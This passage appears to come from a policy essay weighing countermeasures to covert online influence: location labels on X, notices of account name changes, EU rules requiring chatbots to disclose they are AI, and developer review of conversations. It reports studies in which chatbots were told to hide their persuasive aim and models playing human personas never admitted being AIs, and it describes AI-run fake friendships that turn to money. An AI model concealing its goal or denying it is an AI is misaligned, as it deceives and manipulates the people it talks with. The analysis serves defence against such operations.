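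In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's location label placed half of them elsewhere. Over the next 14 weeks, those accounts posted 13.1% less than expected from the trend among the other half. The drop was 21.8% for accounts that had changed their username and 8.3% for those that had not. But on average, posts from the accounts with contradicted locations got as many replies and reposts as before. X puts the label on the profile page, where people scrolling through their feed don't see it.

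The feature therefore seems to restrain operators more than it warns followers. It also affects many accounts with no political aim. Before the change, the mismatched accounts posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others, but leaned no further left or right.

Errors in X's location labels harmed honest users. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) describes three NBC journalists whose labels showed places they had recently visited. The Israeli government accused a man of faking his presence in Gaza, apparently because his account was connected to a British app store. He had once studied in London, and he posted a video of himself among tents. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told Fortune (2025) that people also used faked screenshots to accuse Americans of posting from abroad. Even a correct label can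 endanger someone who criticises a government from inside its borders. X reduces this risk by letting users show a region instead of a country.

The label is more useful to investigators who already have other evidence. Darren Linvill had long suspected that some accounts posing as British supporters of Scottish independence were Iranian. One turned out to be connected through an Iranian version of the app.

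### Telling followers about a new identity

Cuevas and colleagues recommend notifying subscribers when a large channel substantially changes its identity and content, and keeping its old names visible. Facebook already logs old page names and tells followers of popular pages about changes, according to Elmas and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured whether these measures protect anyone. They evidently don't stop people from changing a page's identity, since many of the Facebook pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied had changed their names.

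Most name changes are innocent. On YouTube, about a third of the channels that changed their handle had been repurposed. People marry, change careers or want to be harder to find, and a public list of old names could help a stalker or reveal who is behind an anonymous account. Privately telling existing followers about the change would reveal much less, because many of them already knew the old name. It would also reach the people whose trust a new owner wants to use.

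Neither remedy would catch a persona that keeps its name but changes its subject. A platform could also send a notice when an account changes subject, but it would have sent one about the chefs who began writing about the Israel–Hamas war too. Marking sincere changes of subject as suspicious would discourage people from speaking up about politics.

### Requiring AI to identify itself

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This has little effect on honest users' privacy, but it also does little to reduce persuasion when people already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. In every group, including the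 one that saw no label, at least 98% of people realised it was an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages on 1,601 Americans and similarly found no significant difference in persuasiveness between those labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or left unlabelled.

A third group in the British experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. That cut the shift to 6.3 points. The "Sponsored" labels shown to shoppers had revealed much less about how the AI would try to influence them, which may be why the labels had less effect. The fuller disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign, so using it would also hurt a health agency with an honest message.

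A covert operator won't volunteer its instructions and may not admit to using an AI. In a study by Gressel and colleagues, models playing human personas never admitted to being AIs when asked, though newer models may behave differently. A disclosure rule would matter most for a fake friend, because it would end the pretence during the harmless phase. Someone other than the operator would have to enforce it.

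### Review by AI developers

Gressel and colleagues propose that developers look at how a conversation progresses, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and talk then turns to money. They did not build or test such a system. Developers can already find some operations by linking accounts, as OpenAI did with the International Burke Institute, but that does not show they could recognise a fake friendship early.

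False alarms would be a serious problem because genuine friendships also become more intimate. Suppose one long conversation in 10,000 belongs to a staged campaign, and a system catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 staged ones and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others. The developer would also have to store and analyse months of private conversations about illness, money and family. Those records could leak, and people who knew about the monitoring might stop confiding.

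Starting with the operator's instructions to the model would be less intrusive. A daily plan for befriending a stranger and then asking for a favour reveals the intent before the first message goes out, and a reviewer can read it without seeing anything the target wrote. Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of the instructions operators give to shopping agents. Novelists and scam researchers also write plans like this, so a suspicious one should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban. But a developer can't review anything when the operator runs a downloadable model on its own computers.
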